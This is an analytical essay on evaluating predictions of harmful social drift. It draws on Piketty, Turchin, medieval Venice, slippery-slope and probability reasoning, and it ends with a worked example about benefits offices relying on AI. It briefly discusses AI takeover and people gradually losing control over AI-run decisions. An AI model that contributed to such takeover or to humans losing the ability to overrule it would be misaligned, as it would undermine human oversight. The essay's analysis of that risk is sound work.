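Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) warns that inherited wealth may come to dominate rich societies again. The argument rests on r, the rate of return on wealth, exceeding g, the growth rate of the economy. If a fortune earns 5 percent a year, its owners reinvest all of the return, and the economy grows by 1.5 percent a year, after thirty years the fortune is 4.3 times as large and national income is 1.6 times as large. If the owners instead spend or pay in tax 3.5 percent of their wealth each year, the fortune grows no faster than the economy. The gap between r and g makes inequality rise only if owners reinvest enough of the return.

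Piketty also argues that slower growth raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital. In the long run, he says, a country's capital divided by its annual income equals its saving rate divided by its growth rate, so

capital's share of income = r × (saving rate / growth rate)

With a saving rate of 12 percent, growth of 2 percent and a return of 5 percent, capital is worth six years of income and its owners receive 30 percent of all income. If growth halves, capital rises to twelve years of income, and the owners' share doubles to 60 percent.

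The second step works only if the return stays at 5 percent when capital doubles. Acemoglu and Robinson object that capital usually earns less when it is plentiful. How much less depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can use capital in place of workers. If it is 1, the return halves and capital's share of income stays at 30 percent. If it is 0.5, the share falls to 15 percent in a standard model. Most estimates are well below 1. But advanced automation could raise the elasticity by making it easier for machines to operate without people, so past estimates may be a poor guide.

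Acemoglu and Robinson also tested the claim using data on up to 28 countries between 1870 and 2012, checking whether the richest 1 percent received a larger share of income when r exceeded g by more. In most of their tests the relationship was negative, and where it was positive it could easily have been due to chance. They don't claim to have measured cause and effect. The test is also weaker evidence against Piketty's claim than it looks, because it measures income, while his main concern is wealth, which accumulates over generations. The tests that use twenty-year periods have between 43 and 106 observations, which is very few for detecting a slow process. The data also leave out some of the large losses from wars and stock-market crashes, which Piketty considers important.

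A different problem is that tracking only the top 1 percent's share of income can miss what happens to everyone else. In Sweden and South Africa, that share followed a similar path during the twentieth century, falling until the 1980s and then rising. Yet South Africa reserved 93 percent of its land for the white economy in 1913, while Sweden built a welfare state.

Piketty replied in *Putting Distribution Back at the Center of Economics* (2015) that he doesn't regard r > g as the only or even the main tool for explaining the past century or forecasting the next. He agrees that political shocks and institutions played a large part, and that they partly respond to inequality. That position is reasonable but much weaker than a law. Acemoglu and Robinson also notice that he sometimes describes fortunes that keep growing relative to other incomes, and sometimes a society that settles at a higher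 level of inequality. The first would be a runaway and the second a shift in the steady state, so evidence for one wouldn't establish the other.

### Turchin's forecast for 2020

Peter Turchin, who studies history using mathematical models, is unusual in having given a date. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, he forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. His theory attributes instability to three pressures. Ordinary people's wages fall behind economic growth. More people become rich or highly educated than there are powerful positions to fill, so members of the elite turn on each other. The state goes into debt and loses the public's trust. The model multiplies the three pressures, so if each rises by 30 percent, the combined pressure more than doubles.

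*The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) checked the forecast against a database of riots and of anti-government demonstrations with at least 100 people. Both had been declining in America for decades before 2010, then became about ten times as frequent. Turchin and Korotayev judge the forecast accurate. They finished the analysis in January 2020, before the protests over the police killing of George Floyd and before a crowd stormed the Capitol in January 2021.

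This is a real success, since a forecaster who extended the trend would have predicted continued calm. But it is weaker evidence for the theory than for the accuracy of the forecast. Demonstrations also rose in France, Italy and Spain, for which Turchin and Korotayev had no full model. All these countries experienced the 2008 financial crisis and then the spread of social media, which made protests easier to organise. Either could have produced the increase without any surplus of elites.

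A simpler method also gives the same date. Time reported Turchin's observation that American turmoil had peaked about every fifty years, and counting forward from 1970 gives 2020. Turchin and Korotayev describe this cycle as a separate process that their main theory doesn't include, and they warn against forecasting by counting years. Because both methods led to 2020, the outcome doesn't show which was right, and a decade for which their predictions differ would be a better test.

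Turchin and Korotayev were also evaluating their own forecast. The 2010 letter didn't specify how large an increase would count as success, and Turchin didn't publish the details of the American model until 2013. Peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots after 2010, so someone who took "instability" to mean violence might judge the forecast less successful. Many historians doubt that history repeats itself regularly enough for such models to work, and one successful forecast is only weak evidence against that view.

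Turchin's theory describes long swings between calm and conflict, and Turchin and Korotayev expect a turbulent period to last a median of 10 to 15 years. Even a completely correct forecast, then, wouldn't have been evidence of a bad steady state.

### Venice, where the drift did occur

In medieval Venice, a reinforcing loop between wealth and power did end in lock-in. Puga and Trefler traced it in *International Trade and Institutional Change* (2014), using lists of council members, trading contracts and nearly 7,000 marriages.

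At first, trade opened up Venetian politics. A poor man could sail with a rich investor's goods and keep a quarter of the profit without putting up any money. Zaccaria Stagnario, the grandson of a freed slave, sailed to Constantinople on these terms in 1199. Eight years later he held public office and was investing in other people's voyages. Newly rich merchants like him gained seats in the Great Council, the city's parliament. Between the early 1260s and the mid-1290s, 47 of the council's 162 families lost all their seats, and 50 new families joined.

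Established families responded by restricting who could join the council. After four failed attempts, they won a vote in 1297 that made it easy for recent members to return and much harder for outsiders to enter. By 1323, further laws had limited membership to men whose fathers and grandfathers had sat in the council. The council then used its power to protect its members' wealth. Only nobles could bid to operate the state's galleys, which carried the most valuable goods, and a law of 1324 banned merchants from shipping goods worth more than their own assessed wealth.

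The surviving contracts show the effect. Commoners took part in 51 percent of these trading partnerships between 1241 and 1261, 27 percent between 1310 and 1323, and one of the 34 that survive from 1324 to 1342. The timing of the fall is uncertain because only a few hundred contracts survive, with none from 1262 to 1309. Commoners also kept trading on less profitable routes. But the fall is large and appears even in the records of a single notary who worked both before and after 1324.

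Puga and Trefler's model explains why the rich didn't close the council earlier. Closing it harms merchants who hope to join, and they will revolt if they can win. Suppose each council member has the fighting strength of three other people, because the council controls the state's forces. If rich members are 10 percent of the population and hopeful merchants are 40 percent, the council's strength is 30 against 40, and a revolt succeeds. Once trade has raised the rich to 15 percent and reduced the hopeful merchants to 35 percent, it is 45 against 35, and a revolt fails. A gradual change in wealth crosses a threshold, after which the rich can make their position permanent.

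The excluded resisted, and armed groups tried to overturn the new order in 1300 and 1310. A defector revealed the second plot only the night before. The council then created the Council of Ten, which developed into a secret police. The council had also been admitting families that might have led a revolt. Of its 257 families in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closure. Resistance was a strong counteracting force, but the elite recruited some of its likely leaders and suppressed the rest.

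Historians disagree about the motives. *The Serrata of the Greater Council of Venice, 1282-1323*, Ben Kohl's edition of the laws, describes a gradual reform that lasted more than a generation and that earlier historians had studied from incomplete and inaccurate texts. A lecture from the University of Padua presents the change of 1297 as a way to involve more people in government during a war emergency. The council more than doubled, from about 415 members to 950, so that reading may well be right about the first years. But it doesn't explain why membership became hereditary, or why nobles reserved the best trade for themselves.

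The closure of Venice's council in 1297 kept outsiders out for centuries, with a few exceptions such as families rewarded for their help in a war in 1381. Before the closure, about 1.2 percent of the council's families lost their place each year, and afterwards only 0.14 percent did. The families that had the most seats in the 1200s were still the best connected in the 1400s and 1500s. Venice remained rich and its industry grew, so the steady state was bad mainly for those it excluded.

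In both Venice and America, trade and industry made a small group rich enough to influence the law. The American monopolists, however, faced millions of voters who gained from breaking up their companies. In Venice, the people who could vote on closing the council were the ones who would benefit from closing it. For anyone relying on politics to stop a drift, it therefore matters who controls the decision and whether they gain or lose from the drift.

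### What this record can support

These six cases were chosen by reputation, so they can show which mistakes people make but not how often such predictions fail. Malthus and Marx are famous partly because they made sweeping claims that later events contradicted. A modest warning that came true, such as a prediction that one town would lose its industry, rarely makes anybody famous. Venice biases the sample in the other direction, since historians study it because the elite won.

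A society that has survived every crisis so far may still face a large risk of collapse. Ova calculates that surviving fifteen crises is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a chance of collapse as high as 18 percent in each crisis. If the chance were 5 percent, a society would get through fifteen crises 46 percent of the time. Someone looking back might then think the society was safe, but it would still have a 54 percent chance of collapsing during the next fifteen.

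A prediction can also fail because people believed it. Suppose a disaster has a 40 percent chance of happening if nobody worries, and every 10 percentage points of risk that people perceive lead to safeguards that lower the actual chance by 5 points. If everyone believes the chance is 40 percent, it drops to 20. If people then relax and believe it is 20, it rises to 30. The perceived and actual chances eventually agree at about 27 percent, so in this example the warning reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

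In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of those gases, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. It would be absurd to count the worst forecasts as failures, because the warnings helped prevent them from coming true. Marx's warnings may have had a similar but weaker effect. Ova notes that the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

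Anyone whose prediction failed can also use this explanation as an excuse. To use it fairly, we need evidence that people responded after the warning and acted on the cause it named. Malthus's prediction doesn't pass this test. He recommended late marriage, but families became smaller mainly because married couples limited births, often by methods he opposed.

A prediction can turn out wrong because people heeded it and prevented the outcome. If people treat such predictions as false alarms and learn to ignore new warnings, they may stop building the safeguards that prevented those outcomes. Ova lists a shortage of credible critics among the conditions that would undermine the system's ability to adapt.

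Past recoveries are reassuring only if the forces that produced them still operate. British wages rose in the nineteenth century because new technology increased the demand for labour, and workers gained votes and legal protection at a time when employers and the state needed them. If machines could do nearly all the work, employers and the state would need workers less, as the dependence argument holds, and machines might take over new kinds of work too. So an analyst who cites Marx's failed prediction about wages against a claim about AI has to show that these conditions would continue. Someone who cites Venice also has to show that the comparison holds, because modern elites face large electorates and the Venetian nobles did not.

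As with the bombed Japanese cities, the remedy is to choose cases without regard to how they ended. Researchers could start with every warning of this kind published in a given year, including obscure ones, and check what happened and whether anyone acted on each warning. They would also need to search for harmful drifts that nobody predicted.

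## Deciding who must prove what, and when to act

A resident says that the town's buses are in a death spiral. A councillor answers that the town has always looked after its buses and will do so again. Suppose neither can prove their claim. A court has to rule for one side, so the law puts the burden of proof on one of them, and that side loses if its evidence is too weak. A council studying its buses can leave the question open. The resident's failure to prove a death spiral doesn't show that the buses are safe.

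### What each side has to show

The resident has to show that the loop between passengers and buses is stronger than whatever opposes it. If falling fare income removes ten buses a year and the council's subsidy adds twelve, the service grows by two buses a year.

Jedlička gives an example of a claim that skips this step, a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI keeps improving itself. They say it assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Such a model can show what would happen if nobody intervened, but it can't show that nobody will intervene. Jedlička doesn't meet the same standard when he concludes that gradual scenarios are "rather unlikely", because he lists opposing forces without measuring them.

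The councillor also has a burden of proof. Anyone who says that society will correct itself should name the correcting force, show that it works now, and show that it would still work after society had drifted a long way. If the twelve extra buses are paid for by a national grant that ends in 2028, the councillor can't rely on that grant to support the promise after that year.

*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, an essay by someone who co-wrote the original paper on the thesis, describes how conversations avoid this burden. When someone points out that people may lose their wages, the reply is that the state will redistribute income. When they add that the state may stop needing its citizens, the reply is that democratic culture will hold it in check. When they say that culture may drift too, the reply is that perhaps the economy or the state can fix that. Each reply is reasonable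 by itself, but if the dependence argument is right, all three systems may fail together.

A shared cause can make several failures much more likely to happen together. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 30 percent chance of failing to protect people. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 2.7 percent. But suppose there is a 25 percent chance that all three protect people mainly because they need people. If they do, each independently has a 90 percent chance of failing, and otherwise each independently has a 10 percent chance. Each still has a 30 percent chance of failing overall, but the chance that all three fail is now 18 percent.

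The essay also suggests that researchers avoid the subject because their careers and institutions are built around other risks. That may be true of some, but a person's motive for rejecting a claim is not evidence that the claim is true.

### When one step makes the next more likely

Many claims of drift are slippery-slope arguments, which accept that a first step is harmless but warn that it will lead to a harmful one. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Volokh (2003) asks whether decision A, which you may like, makes it materially more likely that other people will take decision B, which you oppose. He finds several quite different ways in which it can.

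One decision can make a later one cheaper. In Volokh's example, a town is considering street cameras. Twenty percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want cameras with it. Thirty percent of those who like cameras think they cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition therefore gets 42 percent of the vote and fails, while a proposal for cameras alone gets 56 percent and passes. Once the town has paid for the cameras, cost is no longer an objection, and face recognition passes with 60 percent. By supporting the cameras, the voters who wanted them without face recognition helped bring about the result they liked least.

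A decision can also change the mix of voters who make the next one. Suppose half of voters own handguns and oppose a ban by 80 to 20, while the other half favour one by 75 to 25. The ban fails, with 52.5 percent against. The legislature then requires expensive safety training for new buyers, and over the years gun owners fall to 40 percent of voters. Now 53 percent favour the ban, though opinion within each group is the same as before. If the majority keeps adding restrictions that reduce ownership further, this is a reinforcing loop. *Who's in Charge?* describes a similar worry about AI, that people who lose their place in important systems also lose ways of influencing them.

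Volokh also explains when slippery slopes are unlikely. Suppose 30 percent of voters want no cameras, 40 percent want cameras alone and 30 percent want cameras with face recognition. Suppose also that voters at each extreme prefer cameras alone to the opposite extreme. The middle group can vote with those who want face recognition to install cameras, then with those who want no cameras to block face recognition. If voters are well informed and their views stay fixed, face recognition (B) is no more likely after cameras are installed (A) than before. So someone who predicts a slide should say what A changes, whether that is the cost of B, the balance of power or people's opinions.

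Volokh disputes the common reply to slippery-slope arguments that if we can stop now, we can also stop later. He says that different people may be deciding by then. Those who want a first step without the next can't count on everyone else to draw the line in the same place.

It is harder to show that a slippery slope has operated in practice. In 1993, a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, denied that a rule about cigarette machines was a slippery slope toward a total ban on smoking in public places. By 2000, the same commission had banned smoking in restaurants and taverns. Volokh quotes newspaper reports of both events, but the sequence doesn't show that the first rule helped cause the second, since attitudes to smoking were changing anyway. He makes a similar point about England, New York City and Australia, where gun confiscation followed registration. A first step can also make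 the second less likely, for example when a modest gun law satisfies voters who might otherwise have demanded a ban.

Reasons can be easier to check than votes. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* starts from the premise that actions in law and public policy usually need a justification, so an analyst can ask whether the reason given for A would also justify B. For example, if a benefits office lets AI draft its decisions to save money, the same reason supports letting AI make them. But if the office does it because AI catches errors that staff miss, that reason supports keeping both AI and staff.

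Fear of a slippery slope may lead people to reject a useful first step, A, to avoid a later step, B. Volokh suggests that a firm legal barrier to B can help people accept A without worrying that B will follow. A town could also create a technical barrier by buying cameras that don't work with face-recognition software.

### Multiplying the steps

Most claims of drift require several steps to happen, so a claim can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If five independent steps each have an 80 percent chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent.

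This calculation can also go badly wrong. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, which comes to about 2 percent overall, but Trump won. *Multiple stage fallacy* explains the errors. Each stage's chance should be estimated as if Trump had passed all the earlier ones, since a candidate who could do that was stronger than Silver had thought. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Even chances at the remaining two would have given him a 25 percent chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent. The last stage, a contested convention, also turned out to be unnecessary because Trump won enough delegates beforehand. Because people tend to guess middling probabilities, anyone can make an event look improbable by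 dividing it into enough stages.

In an article quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver later wrote that 2 or 5 percent had been too low but 10 or 15 percent would have been appropriate. So the nomination would have been a surprise even with a better method. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier steps into account, but such probabilities are hard to estimate.

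Suppose a claim about AI involves five steps toward lost influence, which all happen if AI becomes cheaper than people at most work and otherwise don't happen at all. If the chance of AI becoming that cheap is 80 percent, each step has an 80 percent chance, and so does the whole chain. Treating the steps as independent would give only 33 percent. One step can also make a later one less likely. If mass layoffs lead voters to demand limits on AI, a later step that requires weak limits becomes less likely, and the chance of the whole chain could be well below 33 percent.

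There may also be several routes to the same end. If the five-step chain has a 33 percent chance and a separate route has a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46 percent. But adding routes can lead to the opposite error, overestimating the combined chance, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses. Someone who lists ten independent routes and gives each a modest-sounding 10 percent gets a combined chance of 65 percent. If the true figure for each route is 3 percent, the combined chance is 26 percent.

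### Updating on evidence

Suppose someone claims that a country's benefits offices are drifting into a steady state in which staff approve whatever AI recommends and can't go back. We start by giving this a 10 percent chance, as if 100 out of 1,000 such claims were true. Auditors then plant wrong recommendations and find that offices that adopted AI early catch far fewer of them than late adopters. If this result would appear for 60 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, it would appear for 60 of the 100 true claims and 180 of the 900 false ones. The probability that the claim is true therefore rises to 60/240, or 25 percent.

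Later, most offices that take decisions back from AI keep them for a year. Suppose that would happen for 30 percent of true claims and 60 percent of false ones. That leaves 18 of the 60 true claims and 108 of the 180 false ones, so the probability that the claim is true falls to 18/126, or about 14 percent.

Only the likelihood ratios matter here. The first result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and the second is half as likely. The odds that the claim is true therefore go from 1:9 to 3:9 and then to 3:18.

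The best source of such a ratio is a count of similar cases. In the bus service example, the warning sign was slow recovery from disturbances. It appeared in 80 percent of the towns that lost their service and 10 percent of those that kept it, a ratio of 8. Another source is a model run many times with the loop and many times without it. Where neither exists, the ratio is a judgement and should come with a range. For example, if the ratio for the first audit is between 1.5 and 6, the probability after that audit is between 14 and 40 percent.

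The starting figure of 10 percent is also uncertain, because the historical record is too selective to show reliably how often such claims turn out to be right. An assessor who started at 2 percent would reach only 6 percent after the first audit, while one who started at 30 percent would reach 56 percent. Assessors should publish their starting figures so that others can see how much of their disagreement comes from the evidence.

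People misuse these ratios in several ways. They may consider only how well the evidence fits their claim. Rising use of AI in benefits offices is almost certain if the offices are losing control, but it is almost as certain if they aren't, so it hardly changes the odds. People may also count the same evidence more than once. If three news reports describe the same audit, someone who multiplied the odds by 3 for each report would go from 10 percent to 75 percent on the strength of a single audit.

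Choosing the ratio after seeing the result is a worse abuse. If a gap between early and late adopters counts for the claim, the absence of a gap has to count against it, or looking for one doesn't test the claim. With the figures above, there would be no gap for 40 percent of true claims and 80 percent of false ones, so finding none would lower the probability that the claim is true from 10 percent to about 5.

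### Acting on a claim that is probably false

The claim about benefits offices has a 14 percent probability of being true, so it is probably false, but it may still be worth acting on. Suppose the offices could have staff decide one case in ten without AI, so that they stay able to check the AI's work, and that this would cost $2 million and halve the risk of a $100 million loss. If p is the probability of the loss, the precaution saves 0.5 × p × $100 million on average, which exceeds its cost when p is above 4 percent. At 14 percent, it saves about $7 million on average.

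In general, a precaution pays if the probability is above

cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

A further measure that cost $10 million and removed the other half of the risk would be worth its cost only if the probability of harm were above 20 percent. The amount of proof needed therefore depends on the proposed action. It makes no sense to demand near certainty before taking a cheap precaution, or to demand a drastic one just because nobody can rule out the danger.

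The formula can justify almost any precaution if the loss is large enough. Someone who put the loss at $100 billion, perhaps because the bad state would last for centuries, could justify the $2 million precaution at a probability of 0.004 percent. No evidence about society can distinguish that probability from one a tenth as large. The precaution may also do lasting harm. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent. A fair calculation counts the benefits a precaution would prevent over as long a period as the harms it would prevent.

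### What waiting is worth

Suppose the offices could instead wait two years for a better audit that would show for certain whether the claim is true. If it is false, as it is with a probability of six in seven, they save the $2 million. If it is true, they take the precaution then, but they may already have passed a threshold after which it no longer works. The table gives the average cost of each choice, excluding the price of the audit.

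| Choice | Average cost, $ million |
|---|---|
| Never act | 14.3 |
| Act now | 9.1 |
| Wait, with no risk of passing the threshold | 7.4 |
| Wait, with a 50 percent risk of passing it if the claim is true | 10.9 |

Acting now is better than waiting only if that risk is above 25 percent. If the offices could save half the precaution's cost by dropping it once the audit cleared them, acting now would be better at any risk above 12.5 percent. A more expensive precaution makes waiting more attractive. If it cost $10 million and the claim had a 25 percent chance of being true, waiting would be better unless the risk of passing the threshold exceeded 75 percent.

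Real audits can be wrong, which makes waiting less valuable. The risk of passing a threshold while waiting is also usually the least certain number in the calculation, and it is what people disagree about most in the case of gradual disempowerment.

### Can gradual harms wait?

Davidson thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. He argues that it may be too late to stop an AI takeover or a coup by the time it is apparent, and that powerful opponents would resist efforts to stop it. By contrast, he says people would see a gradual loss of influence happening, understand it better as it unfolded, and be able to use much more capable AI to respond. If everyone were losing power, they would also all have a very strong reason to act.

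The main reply, from *Disempowerment spirals*, is that the threat may weaken people's means of response before they use them. Raymond D. and Cotton-Barratt recommend containing problems early, while that is easy or still possible. Since nobody knows which threat will come next, they also recommend strengthening society's general ability to respond. Even a visible threat may be hard to act on if each change is small. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* raises the possibility that people will notice subtle losses of control only after they have given up their authority.

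The time left to act depends on how fast institutions lose their ability to respond. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* assumes that they lose 8 percent of their capacity a year, and tests rates from 3 to 15 percent. Half the capacity would be gone in a little over eight years at 8 percent, about four years at 15 percent, and about 23 years at 3 percent. If a reform needed half of today's capacity and took three years to carry out, work on it would have to start within about five years at 8 percent, and within little more than one year at 15 percent. But the evidence for these rates is weak. The paper relies partly on studies of knowledge lost during outsourcing and of people's skills declining by 10 to 15 percent a month when they rely on AI, neither of which measures how fast a government loses its ability to correct itself.

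*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* also questions the hope that future AI will solve the problem. The most capable systems will probably come from large companies or governments, and by then weaker AI will already have changed what those institutions want.

Davidson's point about incentives is strongest if everyone loses power. If a few people keep power, they would be best able to stop the process but have the least reason to, as in Venice.

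Davidson's case for waiting holds for only some measures. Research that better AI will make easier can often wait. It is more urgent to adopt measures that depend on the bargaining power or skills people have now, such as a legal right to have a person review a decision, or keeping enough staff who can do the work. Measurement can't wait, because if nobody tests how many planted errors officials catch in 2027, nobody will be able to find out in 2035. Davidson's plan to respond to problems as they emerge also requires a record from before they emerged.

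### Choosing indicators in advance

Forecasters can be slow to change their minds without such a plan. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at considerably less than 20 percent six months before he wrote that Trump would win it. *Did data journalism lose*, by another election analyst, argues that forecasters could have recognised Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016. If Silver had written down in August 2015 what polling lead by what date would change his forecast, he would have found it harder to explain that lead away.

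A group that wants to monitor a claimed drift can do the following.

1. Write down the claim, its present probability, and the probability at which each possible action becomes worthwhile.
2. For each doubtful link, and for the main counteracting force, choose something measurable that should turn out differently if the claim is true. Chen's predictions about layoffs are a useful model, because each comes with a condition that would count against it.
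3. Fix the source of the data, the places to measure, the date and the value that would change the verdict. The date has to leave enough time to act, so estimate the earliest plausible date of a threshold and subtract the time a response would take.
4. Write down how likely each result is if the claim is true and if it is false.
5. Measure the ability to recover separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a low score for human influence describes only the moment of assessment. An office could switch off its AI for a week and see whether staff can still decide cases.
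6. Give the measuring to people who gain nothing from either result and whose jobs don't depend on the offices they measure.
7. Publish the results on the date, even if they are dull.

The group could use two indicators for the benefits offices. The first is whether, by the end of 2028, early adopters catch at least 20 percentage points fewer planted errors than late adopters. The second is whether, by the end of 2030, at least half of the offices that took decisions back from AI have kept them for a year. With the probabilities used earlier, the group can work out the verdict for each of the four possible combinations of results before collecting any data.

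| Gap of 20 points by 2028 | Half keep their decisions by 2030 | Probability of the claim | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 37% | Add the $10 million measure |
| Yes | Yes | 14% | Keep the $2 million precaution |
| No | No | 9% | Keep the $2 million precaution |
| No | Yes | 3% | Drop the precaution |

This assumes the two results are independent once we know whether the claim is true. If a single cause, such as a change in the kind of cases the offices handle, could produce both results, the second should count for less.

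### A model verdict

Suppose the gap in 2028 is 24 points, and six of the ten offices that took decisions back still make those decisions in 2030. The verdict might read as follows.

The claim is that benefits offices are settling into a state in which staff can no longer overrule AI. There is good evidence that staff in offices that adopted AI early miss more errors, but little evidence that the offices can't recover. Six of the ten offices that took decisions back from AI kept them, mainly because the law requires a named official to answer for each decision. That law would still work if AI improved, but parliament could repeal it. The claim has about a 14 percent chance of being true. People who initially gave it a 5 to 20 percent chance would now give it 7 to 27 percent. A 14 percent chance is high enough to justify having staff decide one case in ten without AI, but not the $10 million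 measure. If, by the end of 2033, fewer than three of the next ten offices have kept the decisions they take back, the probability will rise to 25 percent, because that result is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The offices should then adopt the $10 million measure as well.
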